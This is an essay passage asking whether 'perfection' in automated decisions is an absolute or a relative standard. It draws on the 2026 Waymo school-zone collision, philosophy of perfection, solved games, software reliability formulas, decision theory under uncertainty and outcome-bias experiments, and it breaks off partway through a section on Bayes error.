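# Whether perfection is a relative or an absolute standard for automated decisions

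## What it means to call a decision perfect

To call a decision perfect is to claim that it has no fault, or that nobody could have decided better. Philosophers have long disagreed about what such a claim depends on. On an absolute view, a decision is either perfect or not, whatever its judges think. On a relative view, a decision is perfect only by some person's standard, so two people with different standards can disagree about whether it is perfect without either being mistaken. The disagreement matters in practice for automated decisions, which a machine makes without a person approving each one. Engineers and regulators have to write down in advance what they want the machine to do, and they cannot test whether it decides "as well as possible" until someone defines that phrase.

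On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi with nobody aboard hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The girl got out of a car waiting in a queue and crossed quickly between that car and the large SUV in front of it. The taxi was doing 17 mph in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone. It braked, hit her near its front-right headlight and stopped almost at once. She reported minor injuries.

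Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) presented the event as evidence in the taxi's favour. The taxi had slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, while the company's model estimated that a "fully attentive human driver" in the same situation would have made contact at about 14 mph. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026), Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about thirty years, judged the same event a failure of care. He argued that a careful and competent driver would have been more cautious before the girl came into view, because a child stepping out between cars is ordinary at school drop-off.

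Neither side used the word "perfect", but Koopman took Waymo to be arguing that its taxi had done the best that physics allowed, which is close to the same claim. The question is whether there is a fact about how well the taxi decided that both sides would have to accept, or only two verdicts, one by Waymo's standard and one by Koopman's.

### Aristotle's three senses

In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle distinguished three senses of the Greek word translated as "perfect" or, in W. D. Ross's version, "complete". In the first sense, a thing is complete when none of its parts is missing. In the second, it is complete when nothing of its kind surpasses it, as with a doctor or a flute-player who lacks nothing that belongs to the skill. In the third, it is complete when it has attained its end, provided the end is good.

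Each sense gives a different test for a machine. To test for missing parts, an inspector needs a list of everything the task involves. Software engineers apply a version of this test when they ask whether a program is fault-free, meaning correct on every input its requirement covers. The taxi does fairly well if the list is to detect the pedestrian, brake, stay put and get help (a remote Waymo employee called 911). Koopman's complaint is, in effect, that the list should also include slowing down where children are likely to step out. It is unclear whether the taxi did that. It was traveling 8 mph under the limit, but it had just turned a corner, and the NTSB's account leaves open whether the low speed had anything to do with the school.

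A decision is unsurpassed only relative to others of some kind. If Waymo's model is right, the taxi did better than attentive humans who first react when the girl appears would have, but Koopman thinks it did worse than careful drivers who would have arrived more slowly. Aristotle also noticed that people apply this sense to bad things, as when they speak of a complete thief. Being the best of a kind is therefore no evidence that the kind is worth having, and a machine could be unsurpassable at a job nobody should have given it.

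The taxi fares worst under the test of purpose. If its purpose was to reach the next passenger without hitting anyone, it failed, regardless of what another driver would have done. A decision that misses its purpose fails this test whether the cause was bad luck or carelessness.

### Spinoza on the maker's aim

All three tests need something from outside the decision, whether a list, a kind or an end. Spinoza (1677), in *Ethics Part 4, Of Human Bondage, or the Strength of the Emotions*, asked where people get this standard. His preface starts with the example of a builder. Someone who sees a half-built house and knows the builder's aim will call the work imperfect. Once the builder has carried out the plan, that person and everyone else who knows the aim will call it perfect. So far, judges have no reason to differ, since they all compare the work with the same plan.

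Spinoza next considers a man who sees a work unlike anything he has seen before and does not know what its maker intended. The man cannot know whether the work is perfect, and looking harder would presumably not help, because he cannot see the maker's aim.

After seeing many houses and towers, people form general ideas of them and come to prefer some types to others. Judges then begin to disagree, because each calls a house perfect when it matches his own type and imperfect when it does not, even if the builder finished exactly what he set out to build. People judge natural things in the same way, and conclude that Nature has made a mistake when something fails to match their type. But Spinoza held that Nature acts from necessity and has no aims it could fail to meet. Even the purpose of a house, in his view, is only somebody's desire for the comforts of living in one. He concluded that perfection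 and imperfection are "modes of thinking" that come from comparing things of the same species.

Spinoza took the same view of good and bad as he did of perfection. He gave the example of music, which is good for a melancholy man, bad for a man in mourning, and neither good nor bad for a deaf man. The example shows only that the music's value depends on whom it affects, not that it depends on who is judging. A deaf man can know that a tune will cheer his melancholy neighbour, and all three men can agree on how the music affects each of them.

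Spinoza traced the standard of perfection to human desire, but he kept the words "good" and "perfect". He proposed to set up a model of human nature, to call good whatever we know with certainty brings us nearer to it, and to call people more or less perfect depending on how close they come to it.

The first step of the argument does not settle the Santa Monica case, even though a taxi has a maker with an aim. In Spinoza's example, a house that matches its plan satisfies the person who wanted it, but the girl had no part in Waymo's plan. Koopman knows what the company was trying to do, so he did not choose the careful driver as his standard out of ignorance. He holds that the presence of schoolchildren required extra caution of any driver, whatever the car's maker had in mind.

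### "Tall", "empty" and "perfect"

Linguists have found a related division among ordinary adjectives. Kennedy and McNally, in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* (2005), treat an adjective such as "tall" as placing things on a scale, an ordered set of degrees along some dimension such as height or cost. To call a thing tall, a speaker also needs a cut-off on that scale. For "tall" and "expensive", the cut-off depends on which comparison class the context supplies. NASA's Mars Pathfinder mission, their example, was cheap for a mission to outer space, so "The mission was expensive" is false in a conversation about space missions. Although the cost is the same, the sentence is true in a conversation about things named Pathfinder, a class that includes compasses and mountain bikes.

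Kennedy and McNally call adjectives like "tall" relative, and contrast them with absolute adjectives, which take their cut-off from an end of the scale. "Empty" is absolute because a theatre is empty when it has nothing in it, however well theatres usually sell. "Completely full" is ordinary English but "completely tall" is odd, because "completely" refers to the top of a scale and height has no top. Kennedy, in *Vagueness and Grammar*, explains the pattern by a general rule of economy, under which hearers rely on the conventional meaning of words as far as they can before turning to context.

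Experimental evidence supports the division, though not conclusively. Siu's *'Absolute' Adjectives in Belief Contexts* describes a study by Syrett and colleagues in which adults saw two objects, both long or both short, and took a request for "the long one" to mean the longer of the two. When the same adults saw two partly filled jars, they found a request for "the full one" out of place, and accepted it only when one jar was completely full.

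People call a theatre empty when a handful of seats are taken. Kennedy and McNally can treat this as loose talk, strictly false but close enough to the truth to be useful. Siu thinks this answer fails for reports of belief. Suppose Mary believes that two towels are both clean but that the red one is cleaner. If "clean" meant clean to the highest degree, Mary would believe a contradiction, and plainly she need not. We can interpret the report using a public standard, such as the speaker's, or Mary's private one. Siu therefore drops the rule that puts the cut-off at the top of the scale. If he is right, even words like "empty" leave some room for a standard that varies with the person.

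"Perfect" appears to be an absolute adjective, like "empty". English speakers readily say "almost perfect" but hardly ever "very perfect", and Siu uses "perfectly" to test whether a scale has a top, since "perfectly flat" is fine and "perfectly tall" is not. The word therefore refers to the top of a scale, but someone has to choose which scale. On a scale of impact speed, the best value is zero, and by Waymo's figures the taxi missed it by less than 6 mph. On a scale of delay between the girl's appearance and the first braking, the taxi may have come close to the best its hardware allowed. A scale of slowness has no useful top, since the slowest taxi is one that doesn't move.

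### Parameters and observers

The choice of scale is part of what someone must state before "perfect" has a definite meaning. The full list has five parameters: the purpose of the decision, the information available, the options, the weights on different errors, and the comparison class. The table gives one interpretation of how each side in the Santa Monica case fills them in, although neither side set out its view this way.

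| Parameter | What someone must state | Waymo | Koopman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the decision is for | Reduce the impact once the girl is in view | Keep out of the emergency altogether |
| Information | What the decision-maker could know | What the sensors pick up as she emerges | Also the school, the hour and the other children |
| Options | What it could have done | Brake | Arrive more slowly, or stay away from the school |
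| Weights on errors | How bad each kind of mistake is | No figure | No figure |
| Comparison class | Whose performance is the yardstick | A fully attentive human in the same position | A careful and competent human |

Rough arithmetic shows how much the verdict on a decision depends on which options are considered. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over each foot of road. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces that square by 17² − 6² = 253. A car that began braking at the same spot at less than √253, or about 16 mph, would have stopped before reaching the point of impact. This calculation relies on Waymo's figure for the impact speed (the NTSB confirmed the 17 mph but gave no speed at contact) and ignores the girl's own movement. If it is roughly right, the taxi may have braked as well as any car could from 17 mph, while an approach 2 mph slower would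 have avoided the collision. Waymo would then be right about the braking and Koopman about the approach speed.

Changing the comparison class can also reverse the verdict. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports Koopman's remark that young drivers have quicker reflexes but older drivers have much better safety records, so ranking drivers by reaction time and by crashes may give different results. *Better Than Whom?* (2026), a Changing Lanes newsletter essay on this crash, says the taxi did well by the standard of an average driver but badly by that of a professional. The essay also warns that if people work out what a reasonable driver would have done only after a crash, they can always find another precaution, and no machine could ever be cleared. It grants that this worry has little force here, because the crossing guard and the children were in plain view before the crash.

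Neither side says how much passenger delay a given cut in risk is worth. Decision theorists would ask for a loss function, a rule that assigns each combination of decision and outcome a number measuring how bad it is.

So far, the verdict on the taxi depends on parameters, which is different from depending on the observer. V(d, p) denotes the verdict on a decision d, given a full statement p of the five parameters. The verdict is parameter-dependent if changing p can change V. It is observer-dependent if two judges who know all the facts and make no errors in reasoning can still disagree when p is fixed, in which case V would need a third term for the judge. "Expensive" depends only on a parameter, because once the class is space missions, anyone who adds up the costs gets the same answer. The beauty of a tune is the usual candidate for observer-dependence.

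Making the judge a parameter, as in "perfect by Mary's standard", sometimes removes the difference. If Mary's standard for towels is that they show no mark at arm's length, a stranger can apply it to her towels and get her answer. But if her standard is whatever she approves of that day, writing "Mary's standard" into p only hides the dependence on an observer. A parameter counts as stated when other people can apply it without going back to the person who set it. That condition is hard to meet for machines that engineers score by agreement with human judges, since the judges often disagree.

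### The absolutist and the relativist

Siu uses the labels "absolutist" and "relativist" for a dispute about the meaning of words, and there is a parallel dispute about decisions. An absolutist about decisions holds that once someone has stated the parameters, whether a decision is perfect is a question of fact, though the answer may be hard to discover. For example, whether any braking could have brought the taxi below 6 mph in the distance it had is a question for engineers with access to the car, and the answer does not depend on whether Koopman works for Waymo. On this view, it does not matter that people invented the standard, just as the width of 24th Street in metres does not depend on anyone's opinion even though people chose the length of the metre.

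A relativist can accept all of this and reply that it leaves out what people are arguing about, which is the choice of parameters. Only people's aims can settle that choice. The physics of the crash doesn't determine whether attentive drivers or careful ones are the right comparison, just as examining Spinoza's unfamiliar object doesn't reveal what it is for. And a company that tells the public its car did as well as possible is asking them to accept its list of parameters as the right one, though many others are possible.

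The reply is right about purposes and weights, but it claims too much about the rest. What a car could have done at a given moment, and what its sensors registered, are facts about the car. A judge who leaves out an option the car had has made a factual error rather than shown a difference in taste. People's aims still affect the choice of moment. Waymo's comparison starts when the girl appears and Koopman's starts earlier, and no measurement settles which to use.

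The relativist has a stronger case where nobody can state the parameters in full. Professional drivers follow no single rule about how cautious to be near a school, and Changing Lanes observes that two of them may behave quite differently there without either being in the wrong. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened its inquiry into the crash, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), to find out whether the taxi "exercised appropriate caution". Until someone defines "appropriate" as a speed, a distance or some other condition that a second person could check, investigators have to rely on their own judgement. Two investigators could then agree on every fact about the crash and every written parameter, and still reach opposite findings.

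## Meeting a written requirement without fail: solved games and software

The federal investigators of the Santa Monica crash have to work with the word "appropriate", which nobody has defined for them. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, the rules determine which moves are legal, both players can see the whole board, and everyone agrees that a win is better than a draw and a draw better than a loss. If an absolute standard of perfect decision-making exists anywhere, it should exist in games like this one.

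### Perfect play

A player plays perfectly by never giving up the best result that they could have forced. To make this exact, count a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Let v(s) be the value of position s to the player whose turn it is, meaning the best result that player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. When the game is over, the rules give the value directly. In any earlier position,

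v(s) = the maximum, over all legal moves m, of −v(s after m).

A move m from position s is perfect if it keeps the position's value, so that −v(s after m) = v(s). The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and whatever is good for the opponent is equally bad for the player. Anyone with enough time can work backwards from the finished games to calculate the value of every position, without relying on anyone's judgment.

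The value of an empty noughts-and-crosses board is 0 because neither player can force a win. All nine opening moves keep that value, so all nine are perfect, but they are not equally good against someone who makes mistakes. If the first player opens in a corner, every reply except the centre loses to best play. If the first player opens in the centre, only the four edge replies lose. An opponent who replies at random goes wrong seven times in eight after a corner opening, but only half the time after a centre opening. The corner opening loses this advantage against a child who has learned to take the centre whenever it is free.

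To rank the perfect moves, then, a player needs a description of the opponent. A player willing to risk losing for a better chance of winning also needs to know how much a win is worth compared with a loss. A player can identify the perfect moves without this information, because whether a move is perfect depends only on the results that the opponent cannot prevent.

Draughts, or checkers, has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, too many to work through one by one. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) reported that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and they produced a strategy that never loses with either colour. Their computations began in 1989. Working backwards from finished games, they calculated the outcome of perfect play from all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. Working forwards from the opening position, they followed lines of play until they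 reached positions whose outcome they knew. They could skip most lines, since proving that a player can hold a draw takes only one good reply to each move the opponent might make.

Draughts is only "weakly" solved, because the strategy starts from the opening position. In a "strongly" solved game, such as awari, researchers have computed the result for every position that can arise. If an opponent of the draughts program blunders into a lost position, the proof may not contain the winning reply, so a program that relied on the proof alone might only draw. It would still achieve the value of the game as a whole, but it would miss a win it could have forced and so fall short of the definition above. Both standards are absolute, but they differ, so anyone who claims perfect play has to state which one they mean.

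Expert opinion has no bearing on the result. Grandmasters had suspected for decades that draughts was a draw, and the proof by Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed it. When the team compared the main lines of their proof with published human analysis, they found no errors in their own results and some unimportant ones in the human analysis. A grandmaster who disagreed with the proof would be wrong, unless the proof itself contains an error. The team checked their results throughout, since a bug or a corrupted file can spoil a computation of this length. Even if such an error had given them the wrong value for the game, the correct value would not be a matter of opinion.

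### Fault-free software

Software engineers have to write their own rules, as a requirement that specifies in advance what a program must do for each input. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults*, use "demand" for one occasion on which a program has to act. For the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear plant, a demand is a change in the plant that calls for a shutdown. For aircraft software, it is a whole flight. A program is correct if it executes correctly on every possible demand, which means it can never fail. Any other program is faulty, though it may still go its whole life without a failure if the demands that would expose the fault never arise.

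Bertolino and Strigini describe two camps among the people who assess critical software. The "statistical" camp runs the program on realistic demands, counts the failures and infers a failure rate. The "perfectionist" camp tries to become confident that the program has no faults, by inspecting the code, testing it systematically and sometimes proving mathematically that it satisfies a formal statement of the requirement. In their experience, people who build life-critical software mostly think like perfectionists. They see one more check as raising the chance that the program is free of dangerous defects, rather than as lowering an estimate of how often it fails.

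One formula covers both. P is the probability that the program is fault-free, θ is the probability that a faulty program fails on any one demand, and T is the number of demands it will meet. With probability P the program is fault-free and survives everything. With probability 1 − P it is faulty. A faulty program gets through one demand with probability 1 − θ and, if the demands are independent, through all T of them with probability (1 − θ)^T. Adding the two ways of surviving gives

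probability of survival = P + (1 − P)(1 − θ)^T.

Bertolino and Strigini worked out three cases assuming that P is zero. The table includes one failure rate from each case and also shows the formula's result when P is 0.9.

| System | Demands in its lifetime (T) | Failure rate if faulty (θ) | Survival if P = 0 | Survival if P = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection system of a nuclear plant (2 demands a year for 30 years) | 60 | 10⁻³ | 0.94 | 0.994 |
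| Flight-critical system of an airliner type (400 aircraft, 300 flights a year, 30 years) | 3.6 million | 10⁻⁶ | 0.027 | 0.903 |
| Critical system of a car model (1 million cars, 300 trips a year, 10 years) | 3 billion | 10⁻⁹ | 0.05 | 0.905 |

For the nuclear plant, a claim of perfection adds little, because the system has to act so rarely that a failure rate of one in a thousand gives a 94 per cent chance of a lifetime without failure. The claim matters far more for the airliner, where a rate of one failure in a million flights leaves less than a 3 per cent chance that no aircraft in the fleet ever suffers the failure. As T grows, the second term of the formula shrinks towards zero and the first does not change, so the chance of survival never drops below P.

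Testing alone could hardly show that a system will always meet its requirement. US aviation guidance requires that catastrophic equipment failures be "not anticipated to occur" in the life of all aircraft of one type. If this means a chance below 10 per cent over that lifetime, the failure rate would have to be under about 3 in 100 million flights. Under the usual statistical rule, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 100 million test flights without a failure, roughly 28 times as many flights as the fleet will ever make.

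Nobody can be certain that a program is fault-free, but an assessor can work with a probability. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the program has no faults, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that it will handle any number of demands without failing. Such figures are hard to justify, and Bertolino and Strigini find them plausible only in special cases. One is a very simple program that engineers have checked at length, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold and outputs a single bit. Another is a program that has been proved free of one specific kind of failure, such as deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever. An assessor could also look at how many similar programs from the same company turned out to be fault-free, but Bertolino and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting these statistics. *Conservative claims for the probability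 of perfection of a software-based system*, from the same line of research, describes a way to use the operating history of earlier, similar systems.

A record without failures should also raise P, the probability that the program is fault-free. If a faulty program would fail on each demand with probability θ, then by Bayes' rule n demands without a failure raise P to P / (P + (1 − P)(1 − θ)^n). If P starts at 0.5, 5,000 successes raise it to about 0.993 when a faulty program would fail once in a thousand demands, but leave it at almost exactly 0.5 when it would fail once in ten million. Tests are therefore good at exposing frequent faults but nearly useless against rare ones, which are the faults that matter to an airline.

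A finished program either has a fault or has none, but an assessor may not know which. P, the probability that the program is fault-free, therefore depends partly on who is assessing it. Two assessors with different evidence can reasonably give the same program different values of P.

### "Possibly perfect" channels

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a second use for the probability of perfection. Their work grew out of the difficulty of assessing the reactor protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant where either of two separate channels can shut the reactor down. One channel runs about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible that so much code was fault-free. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might reasonably think it has no design faults.

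Engineers cannot calculate how often two ordinary channels will fail together by multiplying their individual failure rates. A demand that causes one channel to fail is probably difficult, so it is more likely to cause the other to fail too. If each channel fails once in a thousand demands, both may fail on the same demand much more often than once in a million.

Littlewood and Rushby showed that the two probabilities can be multiplied when one of them is a probability of imperfection. Suppose channel A fails on a random demand with probability pA, and channel B is imperfect with probability pB. Assume pessimistically that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The system can then fail only if A fails on the demand and B is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect does not depend on the demand, so given the two probabilities, learning that B is imperfect does not change the probability that A fails.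 The probability that the system fails is therefore at most pA × pB.

Their example sets pA at 10⁻³ and pB at 10⁻², which gives a product of 10⁻⁵. They add another 10⁻⁵ for anything that could defeat both channels at once, including a mistake in their shared safety requirement, for a total of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of the estimated risk comes from this allowance for shared causes. If better engineering cut both probabilities to 10⁻⁴, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would stay just above 10⁻⁵. Past a certain point, extra work on meeting the requirement barely improves safety unless people also become more confident that the requirement is right.

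### Vehicles and learned software

Researchers have since applied these methods to self-driving cars, with more modest claims. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) states the goal for a whole vehicle as an accident rate below some limit, and notes that no existing safety concept guarantees freedom from accidents. It also notes that long-standing methods of assessing vehicle safety have trouble with machine-learning functions, which engineers train on examples without writing out each rule.

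*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the probability of perfection to some of a car's subsystems, which may be fault-free if engineers have verified them against rigorously checked requirements. An assessor can use this as a reason for confidence before road testing starts. With the paper's method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor needs to state only a few beliefs, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below a target. Many probability distributions fit those beliefs, and the assessor uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. The assessor also states the lowest failure rate that current vehicle technology could achieve. If that rate is above zero, the car as a whole has no chance of being perfect, and its chance of driving T miles without a failure goes to zero as T grows.

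High initial confidence can make the necessary test mileage feasible, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), but the tests support a claim only about the software version tested. The assumption of independent demands is also doubtful on the road, where a sudden change in conditions can make a car err several times in a row. Salako and Zhao (2022) accounted for this possibility in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. They found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence should forgo operational testing, because a long run of successes will eventually make the assessor less confident that the system is reliable enough. A plausible reason is that such a run may be evidence only that test outcomes are correlated.

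Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that checks each manoeuvre the driving software proposes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor must intervene if the manoeuvre would break a safety condition that engineers wrote down beforehand, and must otherwise allow it. When the monitor allows a manoeuvre, engineers can often see from what happened next whether it was right. When it intervenes, they can't observe what would have happened otherwise. If a car brakes and stays safe, for example, they can't tell from that alone whether it needed to brake. They have to simulate the alternative, and the result depends partly on their model of how other drivers would have reacted. Salako and Muhammad assume that these simulated results are credible enough and leave the uncertainty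 about them out of their calculations.

Two engineers who share a written requirement but use different simulators could therefore disagree about whether the monitor failed on a given occasion. The absolutist can fairly reply that they disagree about what would have happened, not about the standard. Still, checking a requirement can be much harder on a road than on a draughts board.

### Having the right requirement

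Bertolino and Strigini themselves raised an objection to relying on proof. Even a correct proof is about an abstract object, such as the text of a program, but people depend on a physical computer running that program, and its chips and wires can fail. Littlewood and Rushby leave hardware failures out of their model for simplicity, arguing that engineers understand these failures better and that they are rarer than failures from design faults. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means that "fault-free" describes a design. A machine built to that design may never fail, but nobody can show that it could not have failed.

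A more serious objection is that a system can cause trouble by doing what its requirements demand. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank for a while. Littlewood and Rushby trace this to a monitor that watched for faults in the lines carrying data between the aircraft's systems. Its designers had treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and therefore as a sign of a faulty line. But the aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor raised its alarm and the system reset itself automatically, which blanked the displays. Littlewood and Rushby call the alarm "inappropriate" rather than "incorrect" because the monitor had met its requirement.

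The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket is a better-known but less pure example. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes how the rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. Its guidance unit ran nearly the same software as Ariane 4's, including a routine that served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4, and a number in that routine grew too large for the 16 bits the program had reserved for it. The unit's processor then shut down, as the specification required after any such error. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.

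To that extent the software behaved as its requirement demanded. The board found that the supplier had only followed its specification, and that the project partners had jointly agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements. But the board attributed the loss to both "specification and design errors". Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four. They left the fatal one unprotected because they wrongly reasoned that it could not get too large. The corrective measures in the European Space Agency's *Ariane 501* (1996) cover both kinds of mistake. The agency planned to switch the routine off after lift-off and to stop the processor from shutting down when it detected a fault.

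An absolutist can answer that both stories are about the choice of requirement, and that whether a program meets a given requirement is still a question of fact. This is right, and the absolutist can add that the 40-degree rule was itself wrong as a matter of fact, because it was meant to detect faulty data lines and it picked out one that was working. Engineers can often judge a detailed requirement this way, by comparing it with the more general one it is meant to serve. Because errors so often lie in the detailed requirements, Littlewood and Rushby recommend that the properties a monitor checks be taken directly from the argument for the safety of the whole system.

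This answer has two limits. First, the comparison has to stop somewhere. The detailed rule serves a rule about data lines, which serves a rule about safe flight, which ultimately serves something people want, as Spinoza said of the builder's plan. Second, a requirement rarely matches its purpose exactly. A roll rate threshold that works well in ordinary flight works badly in a stall. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that "perfection" is the wrong notion for the match between a monitored property and the event it is supposed to detect. They would measure the match as a reliability, because it varies from one demand to the next. A program can therefore meet its requirement perfectly even when the requirement serves its purpose only most of the time.

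For many tasks that engineers give to learned software, nobody has written a complete requirement. For example, no one can write down, for every possible camera image, whether it contains a pedestrian. If someone could, there would be little need to train software on examples. Engineers can still state partial requirements, such as keeping to a posted speed limit, and software can meet those without fail. The taxi in Santa Monica was keeping to the limit when the girl stepped out, but that does not settle whether it should have been going more slowly.

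## The best decision on the information available

A bank could require its loan program to lend to everyone who will repay and to nobody else. No program can reliably meet that requirement on the day of the application, because repayment depends on future events. A decision can therefore turn out badly even if it was made well. A "perfect" decision might mean the one that turns out best or the one that was best on the evidence available at the time.

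### Jill and the three drugs

In 1991, the philosopher Frank Jackson described a case in which the best decision on the information available differs from the one that would turn out best. Mason (2013) quotes it in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*. Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. Of drugs B and C, one will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If B is in fact the cure, prescribing it would turn out best, but most people think that Jill ought to prescribe A.

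Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, assigned illustrative values of 100 to a complete cure, −100 to death and 75 to the safe drug, A. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, compared with 75 for A. With these values, Jill should gamble on B or C only if she is more than 87.5 per cent sure that it is the cure.

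The best decision on Jill's evidence is to choose A, even though she knows that A is not the best of the three drugs. A cautious doctor in an easier case could hope that the cautious choice would also turn out best, but Jill can't. Her choice is therefore not an attempt to pick the best drug.

Objectivists hold that the right act is the one that would actually have the best consequences. Prospectivists hold that the right act is the one it would be rational to choose given what the person could know. Mason defends prospectivism, but she doesn't think the example proves it, because Feldman considers a case with the same structure and still insists that the doctor ought to give the drug that would in fact be best. Mason also notes that people use "right" in both senses. If Jill later discovers that blood type determines which drug is the cure, she can say that the right thing would have been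 to prescribe B, and John can say that she did the right thing in prescribing A. They don't contradict each other, because Jill is judging with information she lacked at the time and John is judging by what she knew then.

### Which information counts

"What she knew" is still not exact enough. Mason points out that a prospectivist must choose between the decision-maker's actual beliefs and the beliefs it would be reasonable to have, and must make the same choice for probabilities and values. Actual beliefs may be crazy, and full rationality is too much to ask of anyone, so Mason settles on what a reasonable agent would believe. But "reasonable" is as vague as "appropriate" was in the Santa Monica inquiry, and two judges can agree on everything Jill had read and still disagree about what she should have concluded from it.

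It is also unclear how much thinking the standard assumes. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, a review of a book by the prospectivist Michael Zimmerman, discusses Holly Smith's case of a doctor called Harry, who must choose at once between three treatments. Any of them might cure the patient, but the first might lead to the loss of a foot, the second to the loss of his left hand and the third to the loss of his right hand, which would be worst. Harry could work out exact probabilities from his evidence if he had time. A reliable colleague tells him only that the treatment that risks the foot is not the best on that evidence. A conscientious doctor would apparently still choose it, because he doesn't know which of the other two is better and either could have a worse result.

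Zimmerman counts only the evidence that Harry has used. The reviewer objects that, on this view, Harry's obligation changes if he then finds a spare moment to think. It seems more natural, the reviewer argues, to say that Harry has found out what his obligation was all along. Designers of automated systems face a similar choice. A car's sensors may record a detail that its software has no time to process before the car must brake. The best decision based on all the recorded data may then differ from the best decision based on the data the software had processed, so anyone who calls the braking perfect should say which they mean.

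Feldman mainly objects that nobody could carry out the calculation in full. He counted at least 24,000 drugs available for prescription in the United States, before allowing for doses and combinations, and each choice has at least thousands of possible outcomes. A loan program avoids this problem because its designers have cut the options down to lending and refusing, and the outcomes to repayment and default. Its decision can be the better of those two options and still be worse than offering a smaller loan, which the designers left out.

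### Judging a decision by how it turned out

People find it hard to judge a decision without being influenced by its outcome. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate 15 medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, although 8 per cent of patients die from it. The mean rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, decisions that turned out well scored an average of 0.70 points higher. When Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count, seven said no, although those seven had also given higher ratings to decisions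 that turned out well.

One explanation is that a death suggests the physician had missed a warning sign that the case description left out. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where the description left out nothing relevant. A man turns down a sure $200 for an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from 30 to −30, subjects rated this choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost, but only 9.3 if it would have won.

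Their last experiment paired the better decision with the worse outcome. Each subject read about a game in which another student draws cards for both of them, and a red card wins each of them $20. The student first picks a deck of unknown composition and then switches to an ordinary deck, half red and half black. A red card from the unknown deck is a reason to stay with it and a black card is a reason to leave, so switching after a loss is a better decision than switching after a win. Of the 29 subjects who read that the student had won both times, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the student had lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

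Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. The mean rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure, so the effect does not depend on a small sample of students who saw both outcomes. Only 44 participants said that outcomes should not count. They also rated successes higher, but most participants were not breaking a rule they accepted, which casts doubt on another part of the original result.

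A relativist could take this as evidence that the public has a different standard from decision theorists, and may be right, but the participants answered the question about outcomes after rating the decision and may have been justifying that rating. Those who read about a success also gave outcomes more importance than those who read about a failure. In any case, anyone who counts the death against the physician has to explain what he should have done differently with the information he had, and in this experiment the death does not help explain that.

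Outside the laboratory, outcomes often help people judge decisions. Baron and Hershey give two good reasons to look at them. A bad result can be a clue to what the decision-maker knew, and a run of results can be used to correct the probabilities used in later decisions. If investigators have the complete log of a self-driving taxi's decision, knowing that the taxi hit someone adds little to their understanding of that decision. But the results of a thousand trips by the same fleet may show that its software underestimates how often children step out between cars.

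### The lowest possible error rate

Once someone has fixed the information, the best possible performance is a number. In *Learning to Benchmark* (2019), the Bayes classifier is the rule that always picks the most probable answer given the observed features of a case. The error rate of this rule is the Bayes error, and no other rule that uses the same features has a lower one. For a question with two possible answers, *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) gives an equivalent formula,

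Bayes error = the average, over all cases, of min(p, 1 − p),

where p is the probability of one of the answers given the features.

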